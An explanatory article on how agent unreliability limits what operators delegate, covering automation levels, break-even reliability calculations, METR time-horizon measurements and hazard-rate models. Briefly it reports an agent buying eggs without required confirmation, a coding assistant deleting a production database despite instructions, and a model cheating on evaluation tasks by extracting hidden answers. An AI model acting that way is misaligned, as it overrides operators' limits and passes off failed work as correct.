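# How unreliability in autonomous agents limits what operators will hand over to them

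## What does it mean to hand work to an agent, and how reliable must it be first?

An AI agent is software, usually built around a large language model, that uses tools to take a series of actions toward a goal. Where a chatbot would answer a question and stop, an agent can search the web, open a spreadsheet, write and run a program, send an email, and keep going until it finishes the job or gives up. Firms use agents to change code, manage databases and carry out multi-step office procedures.

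An agent's operator is the person or organisation that puts it to work and decides how closely to supervise it. The term applies whatever the operator's motives, so it covers both a hospital and a criminal gang that runs an agent against the hospital's computers. Autonomy is how much an agent may do before a person has to approve or can step in. It depends more on how the operator sets up the work than on the software. For example, one firm may require a person to approve every payment, while another lets the same agent use the company card freely.

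Operators stay involved in much of the work that agents can already do. A common explanation is that agents are unreliable. An agent that succeeds most of the time may still fail too often, or too badly, to be left unsupervised. Testing that explanation requires knowing how reliable an agent must be, which varies greatly with what the operator stands to gain and lose.

### From advice to action

Engineers had to decide how much to delegate to machines long before language models existed. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a ten-step scale of the ways a person and a computer can divide a decision. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gave the scale the form that later writers usually cite.

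| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
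| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only when its own rules call for it |
| 10 | Acts and takes no account of the person |

For agents, the middle of the scale matters most. At level 5, the agent acts only if a person approves. At level 6, it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time, so someone who is away when the time runs out has approved by default. At level 7, it acts first and then tells the person.

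Parasuraman and colleagues also split work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can have a different level of automation at each stage. A coding agent that can read every file in a project without asking is near the top of the scale for gathering information, but it may still need approval before a change goes live. They warned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. According to NASA teaching material, this means that a higher degree of automation brings more benefit when it works and more trouble when it fails, partly because people who no longer do the work lose track of the situation.

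### Capability and reliability

Early in 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at the *Washington Post*, asked Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, to find cheap eggs for delivery. The agent bought some for $31.43 through the grocery service Instacart. Fowler had not authorised a purchase, and OpenAI's safeguard required the agent to get the user's confirmation before buying anything.

The agent that bought the eggs could find a shop, fill a basket and pay, which is most of what one would want from such an agent. Capability is what an agent can do at least some of the time. Reliability is how consistently and predictably it does the task, and how bad its failures are. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), who recount the egg purchase in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that these are separate properties, because a highly capable system can be unreliable and a modest one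 can be very reliable within its range.

They complain that developers mostly report a single number, the average share of tasks that an agent completes. Two agents might each fail on 5% of customer requests, but one fails on every refund in a foreign currency and nothing else, while the other fails at random. Their average accuracy is the same, but an operator can send the currency refunds to a human clerk and leave the rest to the first agent. The operator can't divide the work this way with the second agent because its failures are random. The average also counts a badly formatted reply the same as a deleted file. In *New Paper*, the essay announcing the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan compare an agent to a coworker. People call coworkers reliable if they get things right consistently, cope when conditions are poor, admit when they are unsure, and make mistakes that someone can fix.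 The study turns these expectations into twelve metrics.

### Too much trust and too little

Operators can overestimate or underestimate reliability. In 1997 the human-factors researchers Parasuraman and Riley called these errors misuse and disuse. Misuse is overreliance, in which people stop monitoring the machine or accept its output in place of their own judgment. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped. They used a third term, abuse, for designers and managers automating whatever they can and leaving people the remaining tasks, without regard for how well people perform them.

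Disuse often starts with false alarms, and Parasuraman and Riley attribute many of those to designers ignoring how rare the danger is. Suppose a fault occurs once in a thousand cases, and an alarm catches 99% of faults but goes off wrongly in 1% of sound cases. There will then be about ten false alarms for every real one. People who learn this from experience understandably switch the alarm off, and lose the real warnings too.

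*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of people trusting automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over as it flew the aircraft into a crash. In paper mills, some workers rejected automatic controllers and lost part of the benefit.

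Lee and See define trust as the attitude that someone or something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow, though an operator may trust a system and still be too busy to switch it on. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust leads to misuse, and distrust leads to disuse. Trust has poor resolution if a large improvement in the machine hardly changes it, and it lacks specificity if people trust or distrust the whole system regardless of which function is at work. The owner of the foreign-currency agent above needs specificity most.

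An operator with a well-calibrated estimate that an agent succeeds 97% of the time may still not know whether 97% is enough. That depends on the stakes. A 97% success rate is enough for sorting holiday photographs but not for closing valves in a chemical plant.

### The break-even rule

Let p be the probability that an agent completes a task correctly. A success is worth B to the operator, and an uncaught failure costs L. A human check costs c per task, including the cost of delay, and catches a fraction q of failures before they do harm. A caught failure yields nothing and costs only the check. The operator has three options.

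| Option | Expected value per task |
|---|---|
| No agent | 0 |
| Agent without a check | pB − (1 − p)L |
| Agent with a check | pB − (1 − p)(1 − q)L − c |

An agent without a check beats no agent when pB is greater than (1 − p)L. Collecting the terms in p gives

p > L / (B + L).

The break-even reliability, the success rate at which expected gains equal expected losses, depends only on the ratio of the loss from a failure to the gain from a success. If the loss equals the gain, the agent has to succeed more than 50% of the time to produce a net gain. If the loss is 99 times the gain, it has to succeed more than 99% of the time.

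To see when the check earns its keep, subtract the value of working without it from the value of working with it. The gains from success cancel and leave (1 − p)qL − c: the loss that the check prevents, less what the check costs. So, among operators who use the agent at all, dropping the check pays when

(1 − p)qL < c.

The case for review depends only on how often failures happen, how expensive they are, and how many the reviewer notices. B does not appear in this condition, so it doesn't matter how lucrative the task is.

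Checked use is better than no use when p > (c + (1 − q)L) / (B + (1 − q)L). A good reviewer can bring this threshold far below the break-even reliability for unchecked use.

Suppose an attacker sends an agent against many computers, where a successful break-in is worth $500 and a failed attempt costs $1 in computing time. The break-even reliability is 1/501, or about 0.2%, so the attacker breaks even with 500 failures for each success. Human review at $20 a task would always cost more than it saved, since it could save at most $1 per attempt.

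A defender uses an agent to repair the same kind of computers. A successful repair is worth $1,000, but a botched one takes down a system that customers depend on and costs $100,000. The break-even reliability is 100,000/101,000, or about 99%. The defender could be right to supervise the agent closely even if the other operator, using the same model with the same success rate, is right to let it run on its own.

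Suppose the defender can have each repair reviewed for $20. If reviewers catch 90% of failures, review costs more than it saves once the failure rate falls below 20/90,000, or 0.022%. If they catch only 13.6%, a rate researchers have measured among human reviewers, the threshold rises to 20/13,600, or 0.15%. The table gives the defender's expected value per task.

| Success rate | No check | Check, q = 0.9 | Check, q = 0.136 |
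|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | −$4,050 | $430 | −$3,390 |
| 99% | −$10 | $870 | $106 |
| 99.9% | $899 | $969 | $893 |
| 99.99% | $990 | $979 | $971 |

In the row for 99.9%, the defender should keep the check if the reviewers are good, but does slightly better to scrap it if they are poor, even though the agent is the same. Weak human review therefore makes autonomy rational at a lower success rate, but it doesn't make autonomy safer. The defender who scraps the poor check has an expected loss of $100 on every repair, against $10 for the defender with good reviewers. Poor review also does little for agents that are not yet good enough to work alone. Without review, the agent is worth using from a success rate of 99.0%. Reviewers who catch 90% of failures lower that threshold to about 91%, while reviewers who catch 13.6% lower it only to 98.9%.

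*READY or Not* (2026), a study of how businesses can qualify agents for deployment, reaches a compatible result with a different method. It varies the assumed success rate of the people who handle the cases that an agent passes on. With that rate at 80%, no policy that let the agent handle any cases itself met a reliability target above 77.5%, and on average 76% of cases still went to a person. Which targets could be met depended more on the quality of review than on the agent's capability.

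The cost of a check matters as much as its quality. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that computing power and accumulated knowledge lower the cost of automating a task, while slow feedback and scarce expertise raise the cost of verifying it, which puts firms under pressure to deploy agents without verification. Under the break-even rule, if a repair is so intricate that a proper review takes $500 of an expert's time instead of $20, even reviewers who catch 90% of failures are worth paying for only when the agent's failure rate is above 0.56%, 25 times the earlier figure. An agent with a failure rate between the two figures would therefore lose its review without having become more reliable.

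### Earlier versions of the same calculation

The closest precedent for this three-way comparison is in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999). The paper describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that examined each email a user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It then did nothing, asked the user, or prepared the appointment without asking. Each choice has one value if the user wants the service and another if not, so its expected value plotted against the probability is a straight line. Acting without asking has the best result if the guess is right and the worst if it is wrong, while asking falls in between. The points where the lines cross give two thresholds. LookOut did nothing below the lower one, asked between the two, and acted above the upper one.

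Horvitz saw that the thresholds have to change with circumstances. An unwanted window is more disruptive when the user is deep in another task, so the program needs more certainty before it opens one. Users could set the two thresholds by hand, and Horvitz remarked that doing so implicitly puts a value on the outcomes. The break-even rule has the same geometry, although it deals with whether the agent will succeed, while the doubt in LookOut was about what the user wanted.

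A year later, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, offered an expected-value test for whether a person or a machine should watch for failures. The test uses the rates of missed failures and false alarms for both, the benefits of right decisions and the losses from wrong ones, and the probability that a failure occurs.

The alternative to an agent is usually a person, who also makes mistakes, but the break-even rule simplifies by treating that alternative as worth zero. Suppose a person succeeds with probability h and costs k in labour, success is worth V and failure costs L whoever does the job, and the agent's running cost is negligible. The agent then has the higher expected value when p > h − k/(V + L). It can be slightly less reliable than the person it replaces, by a margin equal to the labour saved divided by the total stakes. With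 $1,000 of labour and $101,000 at stake, that margin is about one percentage point, so the agent needs a success rate of about 99% to replace a flawless person and about 96% to replace someone who succeeds 97% of the time.

The condition for no longer checking an agent's work comes from the cost-loss model, which meteorologists have used since at least the 1950s to work out when a forecast justifies a precaution. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies the model to AI answers that may be faulty. If an answer has a 30% chance of a fault, reviewing it is worthwhile if the review costs 20% of the loss it would prevent, but not if it costs 40%.

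Sheridan, who contributed to much of this work, came to doubt its reach. In a comment in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he suggests that a science of dividing functions between people and machines "may be an unachievable objective", and expects large systems to keep depending mostly on experience and trial and error. That seems a good reason not to treat the thresholds as precise. It matters less for the comparison between the attacker and the defender, because a tenfold error in any of the dollar figures would not close the gap between their thresholds.

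### When the assumptions fail

The rule assumes that p is known. This assumption is nearly harmless for the attacker, because a single success in 25 tries shows, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is above 0.2%. The defender needs far more evidence. If an agent has never failed in n independent trials, its failure rate is, with the same confidence, below roughly 3/n. To show that failures are under 0.022%, the defender needs about 13,500 repairs in a row without a failure, on tasks that resemble the real ones, and has to start again whenever the agent changes. Few operators will do this, so most will act on an estimate, and overtrust becomes misuse when that estimate is wrong. A defender who believes an agent is 99.9% reliable when the true figure is 98.5% expects to gain $899 per unchecked repair but loses $515 on average.

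Losses may also have no clear upper limit. L is an average, and rare disasters can dominate an average without appearing in a sample. If one botched repair in a thousand costs $100 million instead of $100,000, the average loss roughly doubles, and the tolerable failure rate for unchecked use falls from about 1% to 0.5%. An operator who has examined fifty failures will almost certainly not have seen one of the $100 million ones. In July 2025 a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted an entire production database, although its instructions forbade such changes. Anyone who had set L at the cost of an ordinary bug would have greatly underestimated the loss. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that for high-stakes autonomous work, agents would need "3-5 'nines'", meaning 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, before unpredictable failures stopped mattering. The defender's 99.978% falls inside that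 range. An average is the wrong guide for a loss that would ruin the operator, and Sheridan and Parasuraman discussed criteria other than expected value.

Break-even reliability also depends on who bears the loss, since each party has its own B and L. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to pass a task to an AI system and how hard to check the result, while the employer bears losses of its own. More checking effort raises the catch rate, with diminishing returns. In the paper's illustrative setting, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. Success is worth 8 to the worker and 14 to the employer, failure loses them 6 and 12 respectively, and the employer bears only 0.3 of each unit of the worker's effort. If doing the task by hand takes 2.5 units of effort, passing it to the AI unchecked leaves the worker 1.1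 units better off and the employer 1.85 units worse off, without anyone being lazy or deceived. A small change in a worker's skill at checking can also switch the best choice in the model from careful review to none.

Failures may not be independent. If they come in clusters but their losses simply add up, the expected values still hold, although the bad months get worse. The expected values no longer hold when one error causes others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) starts with a rule much like the one above, in which the operator reviews every action if the expected harm exceeds the cost of review and none otherwise. It then lets errors spread through unreviewed actions, and the best policy becomes to review only some actions. With harm at a third of the cost of review, that policy leaves 78% of actions unreviewed, and with harm at four fifths of the cost, only 8%.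 The simple rule would review none in either case. For work that passes through several agents, *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) gives a cautious bound that doesn't require independence: the chance that something goes wrong is at most the sum of the failure chances at each stage.

The other way concerns the checker, which may share the agent's blind spots. Such a checker catches the easy failures and misses the ones that matter, so a q measured on ordinary errors will be too high. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that a model judging its own work produces this kind of correlated error, and recommends evidence that does not depend on the model's account of itself, such as test results, database fields and transaction receipts. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, describes automation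 bias, people's tendency to follow a machine even against contrary evidence, and argues that merely placing a human in front of the machine creates a false sense of security.

Finally, the rule assumes that a check never spoils correct work. If reviewers wrongly block a share f of correct work, the check is worth having only if it prevents more than c + pfB in losses. For the defender with good reviewers, blocking 5% of sound repairs adds about $50 to the $20 price of review, and the failure rate below which the check isn't worth having rises from 0.022% to 0.078%. Reviewers can also introduce new errors. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) assigns reviewed items a fixed residual error rate, whatever the machine's accuracy. If people leave 1% of items wrong, a machine that is right more than 99% of the time does better without them, even when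 review is free. Kahn gives an example from the US Navy, whose F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from a carrier because the flight computer sets the angle of climb and a pilot's corrections make a crash more likely.

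## How quickly do small errors add up over a long task?

The break-even rule uses the chance that an agent gets a whole task right. An agent works through a task in steps, such as opening a file, running a search or changing a line of code, so that chance depends on how it does at each step and on how many steps there are. In the simplest model, every step carries the same chance e of an error that nobody repairs, errors at different steps are independent, and one unrepaired error means the task fails. Over T steps the agent then succeeds with probability

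(1 − e)^T.

| Per-step error rate | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

The figures nearly repeat along the diagonals because success depends almost entirely on the product eT, the number of errors expected over the task. With one expected error, the agent finishes about 37% of the time. If its tasks become ten times as long, its per-step error rate must fall tenfold for it to stay as reliable.

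Suppose the attacker and the defender from the break-even example both use an agent with a 1% error rate per step. The attacker needs a success rate of only 0.2%, so they could let the agent run for about 618 steps before the attempt stopped being worthwhile, provided a failure still cost only $1. The defender needs a success rate slightly above 99%, so they couldn't let the agent take even one step unchecked. For a 100-step repair, the defender needs an agent that makes an unrepaired error at most about once in 10,000 steps.

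Fixing mistakes matters as much as avoiding them. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten. Its uncorrected error rate falls to 0.1% per step, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 36.6% to 90.5%. A coding agent can run tests after each change, which gives it many chances to catch and fix mistakes. An agent that sends emails or transfers money has fewer chances because it can't undo those actions.

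The formula is hard to apply directly to real work because there is no agreed way to count steps. One step may be reading a date off a page and another may be redesigning a database. Researchers have mostly measured a task's length by how long it takes a person.

### Time horizons

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of computing tasks and had AI agents attempt the same ones. They estimated each agent's 50% time horizon, the length of task it would complete half the time. In the revised paper, they put the horizon of OpenAI's o3, then one of the leading models, at about 110 minutes, and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

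METR's later test suite has 228 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how it works. Typically about four people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks, it couldn't get a valid measurement this way and used an expert's estimate instead. Each agent attempts every task six times. METR then fits an S-shaped curve to the results, in which the success rate falls as the logarithm of human time rises, and uses it to find the task lengths at which the agent's success rate is 50% and 80%.

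A two-hour horizon refers to two hours of serial human labour, not two hours that an agent can work unattended, as one of the method's main authors explained in a January note for METR (2026). According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR times are also new to the work, like a freelancer on a first day, so someone who knew the project would often need less time. METR counts a task as long only if nobody could easily split it up, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

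In March 2026, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's February figures for the same model were 14.5 hours at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. METR then corrected a statistical mistake, which METR (2026) says lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

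METR published its newest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026), relaying a report by the news site The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that AI can finish now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The same models still did worse than people on open-ended work that calls for judgement.

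These horizons are rough estimates. METR warned in May 2026 that its task suite could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, and its November update added much longer tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounting for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

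When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model attempted to cheat more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon METR measured depended heavily on how it counted such runs. For an operator, these runs are failures, and worse than an ordinary wrong answer because the result looks correct.

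### An agent's half-life

If an agent can do an eight-hour task, why can't it do a sixteen-hour task by doing two eight-hour tasks in a row? Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, answers with a model from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. The model is based on the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next stretch given no failure so far. Ord assumes that an agent's hazard rate is the same for each minute the task would take a human.

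This is the compounding formula again, with minutes in place of steps. It implies that success decays exponentially, as a radioactive substance does, and that an agent's 50% horizon is its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. Doubling the length of any task squares the chance of success. If h is the half-life, the chance of completing a task of length t is

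2^(−t/h),

and the longest task that the agent completes with probability p is h × ln p / ln 0.5.

An agent with a half-life of 4 hours has a 0.29% chance of failing on each minute of human work. Its 80% horizon is 0.322 times the half-life, or about 77 minutes. Its 90% horizon is 36 minutes, and its 99% horizon is only about 3.5 minutes. Each tenfold cut in the acceptable failure rate divides the horizon by about ten, so at 99.9% the agent is limited to tasks that take a person 21 seconds. An operator who needs 99% reliability would consider this agent suited only to very small jobs, even though it can sometimes do half a day's work.

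The constant-hazard model needs only one number per agent, yet Ord found that it fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve, which needs two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio between them is 3.9, while a constant hazard would give 3.1. Ord considered this close enough given how noisy the data were.

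Later AI models fit the half-life pattern less well. In August 2025, tdo (2025) relayed METR figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 in *tdko's Shortform*, giving horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 5.5. The February figures for Claude Opus 4.6 give a ratio of nearly 14. Based on its 50% horizon, a constant half-life would predict an 80% horizon of well over four hours, but METR measured one hour.

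People's success rates also don't fit a constant hazard. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, they would succeed about 0.4% of the time on 12-hour tasks, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but he also noted that the data pool people of different ability, and a mixture of good and bad performers can produce the same pattern.

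### When the hazard falls

In early 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution, which adds a second number, k, to describe how the hazard changes. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and Ord's model returns. If k is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a machine that wears out. Below 1, it falls, as it does for a product whose defects mostly show up soon after purchase. With the 50% horizon still written as h, the chance of success becomes

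2^(−(t/h)^k).

Hamilton estimated that k was below 1 for every model, which means the hazard falls as a task goes on. This persuaded Ord to withdraw the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). Most agents had a k of around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for people. The value changed little between older and newer models, and the newer ones improved by having a lower hazard throughout.

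If the 50% horizon stays fixed, a falling hazard improves results on long tasks but worsens them on short ones. The table shows the effect on the agent with a 4-hour horizon. The last column uses METR's type of curve, the log-logistic, in which the chance of success is 1/(1 + (t/h)^b). With a slope b of 1, it resembles the Weibull curve on long tasks.

| 50% horizon of 4 hours | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Log-logistic, b = 1 |
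|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 77 minutes | 36 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 90% horizon | 36 minutes | 10 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 3.5 minutes | 12 seconds | 2.4 minutes |
| Success on an 8-hour task | 25% | 35% | 33% |
| Success on a 16-hour task | 6% | 20% | 20% |
| Success on a 40-hour task | 0.1% | 6% | 9% |

With a Weibull k of 0.6, the agent completes a 16-hour task three times as often as the half-life model implies, but its 99% horizon shrinks from three and a half minutes to 12 seconds. The half-life model is therefore too pessimistic about the agent of an attacker who can tolerate many failures for an occasional long success, and too optimistic about that of a defender who needs near-certainty.

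### Why nobody knows the 99% horizon

For tasks of one to sixteen hours, the success rates in the Weibull and log-logistic columns differ by at most about six percentage points. But their horizons for 99% success differ by a factor of twelve, and on METR's actual data Ord reports a factor of twenty, with the Weibull giving the shorter horizon.

The gap comes from how each curve approaches 100% success on very short tasks. On a logarithmic scale of task length, the log-logistic curve is symmetrical around its midpoint, so if success drops steeply on long tasks, failures must fall off equally steeply on short ones. The Weibull curve is asymmetrical, so success can drop steeply on long tasks while failures decline more gradually as tasks get shorter. In the example above, making a very short task ten times shorter cuts the failure rate tenfold under the log-logistic curve but only fourfold under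 the Weibull. Reducing failures from 20% to 1% therefore requires much shorter tasks under the Weibull curve.

Both curves fit the data from the middle of the range, so that data can't show which is right. Hamilton found that the log-logistic fitted slightly better overall, while Ord slightly prefers the Weibull as the more plausible account of how things fail. Telling the curves apart would require testing on short tasks. On a 2.4-minute task, the log-logistic agent in the table fails 1% of the time and the Weibull agent about 4%, so the test would need a few hundred unrelated tasks of about that length. METR has only 228 tasks of all lengths, and they fall into 79 families whose members tend to succeed or fail together.

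METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. It says it would need many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. It also says a few faulty tasks could distort the result. If one task in a hundred has a broken scoring program, for example, even a flawless agent can't score above 99%. METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar pace to the 50% and 80% horizons. That is reasonable, but without a starting point, operators can learn little from a growth rate about what an agent can do now.

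Both curves may also be wrong at the short end. Nguyen and Fithian used the data to estimate the shape of the relation between human time and difficulty for AI, and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Under a constant hazard, an agent with a half-life of 30 minutes should complete about 95% of two-minute tasks and half of 30-minute ones, yet the two lengths seem almost equally hard. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though each is a tenfold increase. If an operator cuts a half-hour job into five-minute pieces, each piece may also be almost as likely to fail as the whole job.

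### Hard tasks or long ones?

A falling hazard suggests that an agent makes its worst mistakes early in a task and then becomes more reliable. METR's success rates don't show this directly, because they compare short tasks with long ones and don't track the hazard within a single task.

Ord's original paper raised another possibility in a footnote, that some tasks may be harder than others of the same length. If half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 1 hour, the hazard is constant within each group but falls over time for all tasks together. Across all tasks, the chance of failing in the first hour is 27%. After eight hours without a failure, the chance of failing in the next hour is 4.5%, because nearly all the hard tasks have already failed, leaving mostly easy ones.

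METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that much of the effect is of this kind. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, which is around its 50% horizon, the agent succeeded in all six attempts on about a third of the tasks, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every attempt, only about 3% of the tasks would have had the same result all six times. Most of the uncertainty about whether GPT-5 would finish a two-hour task therefore came from not knowing which task it would be given.

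This mixture of tasks is better for operators than a single success rate suggests, provided they can recognise the tasks that fail and keep them back, as with the foreign-currency refunds. If the risk of failure at each step really falls as the work proceeds, it would instead make sense to watch the first steps closely and relax later. METR's published curves are consistent with both explanations. The mixture helps less when operators can't tell the tasks apart in advance, and repeated attempts won't succeed on the third that the agent always fails. It also limits how much an operator can gain by having several copies of the same agent vote.

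### Experiments with longer and longer tasks

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran the largest experiment that deliberately varied task length, reported in *Beyond pass@1*. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted them by how long a person would need: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to 2 hours, and more than 2 hours. Ten models attempted each task three times under each of two set-ups, for 23,392 completed runs. In the basic set-up, average success was 76.3% on the shortest tasks, and 59.8%, 50.5% and 52.1% on the three longer groups, in order of length.

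Every model did worse on the longest tasks than on the shortest. The paper concludes that reliability decays faster than compounding would predict, and attributes this to errors that lead to further errors. To test this, it assumes that long tasks (30 minutes to 2 hours) have four times as many steps as short ones, so the predicted success rate is the short-task rate to the fourth power. The paper compares this prediction with the actual rate for Qwen3 30B, and its other results allow the same comparison for the remaining models.

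| Model | Short tasks | Predicted on long tasks | Observed on long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 33.0% | 22.2% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 81.1% | 78.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 74.5% | 84.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.7% | 29.5% | 62.6% |

Only Qwen3 30B and GLM-4.5 Air did worse than predicted on long tasks. The other eight models did better, though some by margins well within the error bars. The paper's other example, Mistral Nemo, scored 12.1% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, well below the predicted 28.6%. It also scored 12.1% on long tasks, above the predicted 8.2%.

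The conclusion also depends on the assumed number of steps. Measured in human time, the long tasks are perhaps thirty times as long as the short ones, rather than four times. If the chance of failure per human minute were constant, DeepSeek V3 would then have a success rate of about 11% on long tasks, but its actual rate was 84.8%. The study is good evidence that longer tasks are harder, but it gives little support for any particular rate of decay.

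Part of the difficulty is that tasks that take a person the same time can take an agent very different numbers of steps. Document tasks that took a person 45 to 60 minutes often needed only 4 to 8 agent actions, while software tasks of the same length needed 15 to 25. When Khanal and colleagues gave partial credit for completed parts of a task, software engineering scores fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while document processing scores fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. An operator who extrapolated from one kind of work to the other would badly misjudge how performance changes with task length.

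The researchers also looked for what they call meltdowns, in which an agent stops making coherent progress and starts to repeat actions, contradict its earlier findings or invent results. They detected meltdowns by a sudden jump in how haphazardly the agent switched between tools over five consecutive steps. The strongest models melted down most often, in up to 19% of runs, which the researchers attributed to those models' more ambitious plans. Giving agents a notepad for recording observations did not improve any of the ten models' results on long tasks, and it made some models' results worse.

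Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, used artificial tasks to control length more closely. In three kinds of task, a model had to track account balances, follow a variable through a series of assignments, or apply a series of edits to a text. In the fourth, it had to follow a hidden chain, using a tool at each point to find the next. A program can check every answer exactly and the number of steps is known, so these tasks come closer to testing the compounding formula directly. Over 10,664 runs with nine models, exponential decay fitted better than a straight line or a sudden drop in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task.

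Success rates fell most on the hidden chain. Seven of the nine models completed every two-step chain, but at sixteen steps none succeeded more than a third of the time. For the better models, the decline looks more sudden than steady compounding would produce. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded on every four-step chain and 87% of eight-step chains. Steady compounding would give it a success rate of about 75% at sixteen steps, but its actual rate was 13%. The published rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests only fifteen attempts at each length, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to chance.

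Mittal also tested a common explanation for such failures, that a model loses track as its record of the conversation grows. Success declined faster when the models were given a shortened record of the same steps. When all the operations were in a single message, success declined at almost the same rate as when they were spread over many turns, though it started lower. Mittal concludes that the number of dependent steps causes the decline, and that firms that trim an agent's history to save money may be making the agent less reliable.

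These results are not a safe guide to the best current agents. Khanal and colleagues tested only models with openly available weights. The proprietary models in Mittal's experiment, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, were already small, cheap models when they came out in 2024 and 2025. Agents that can finish a week of human work clearly do not collapse after sixteen steps. The experiments are better evidence of how and why performance declines than of how early the decline begins.

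### Correlated errors and recovery

Researchers in both studies noticed that errors come in runs. An agent that misreads a file will go on to edit the wrong function, test the wrong thing and report success. If one unrepaired error is enough to fail the task, this clustering makes the chance of failure rise more slowly with task length than the formula predicts.

Suppose an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong on average and its tasks have 100 steps, so it averages one error per task. If the errors are independent, 63% of tasks contain at least one. If errors instead cluster, so that any task that goes wrong contains twenty of them, the average is still one per task, but only 5% of tasks contain any error and the other 95% succeed. Errors after the first fatal one don't change the success rate, although they may make the failure far worse.

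Clustered errors do harm when an agent could have recovered from an isolated one. A single mistake in a coding task may show up in the next test, but an agent that has made ten further changes based on a mistaken assumption has much more to undo and may no longer look for the cause. In Mittal's runs, agents rarely got back on course after an error. This is why it helps to check a long task partway through, when the operator can catch an error before the agent builds on it.

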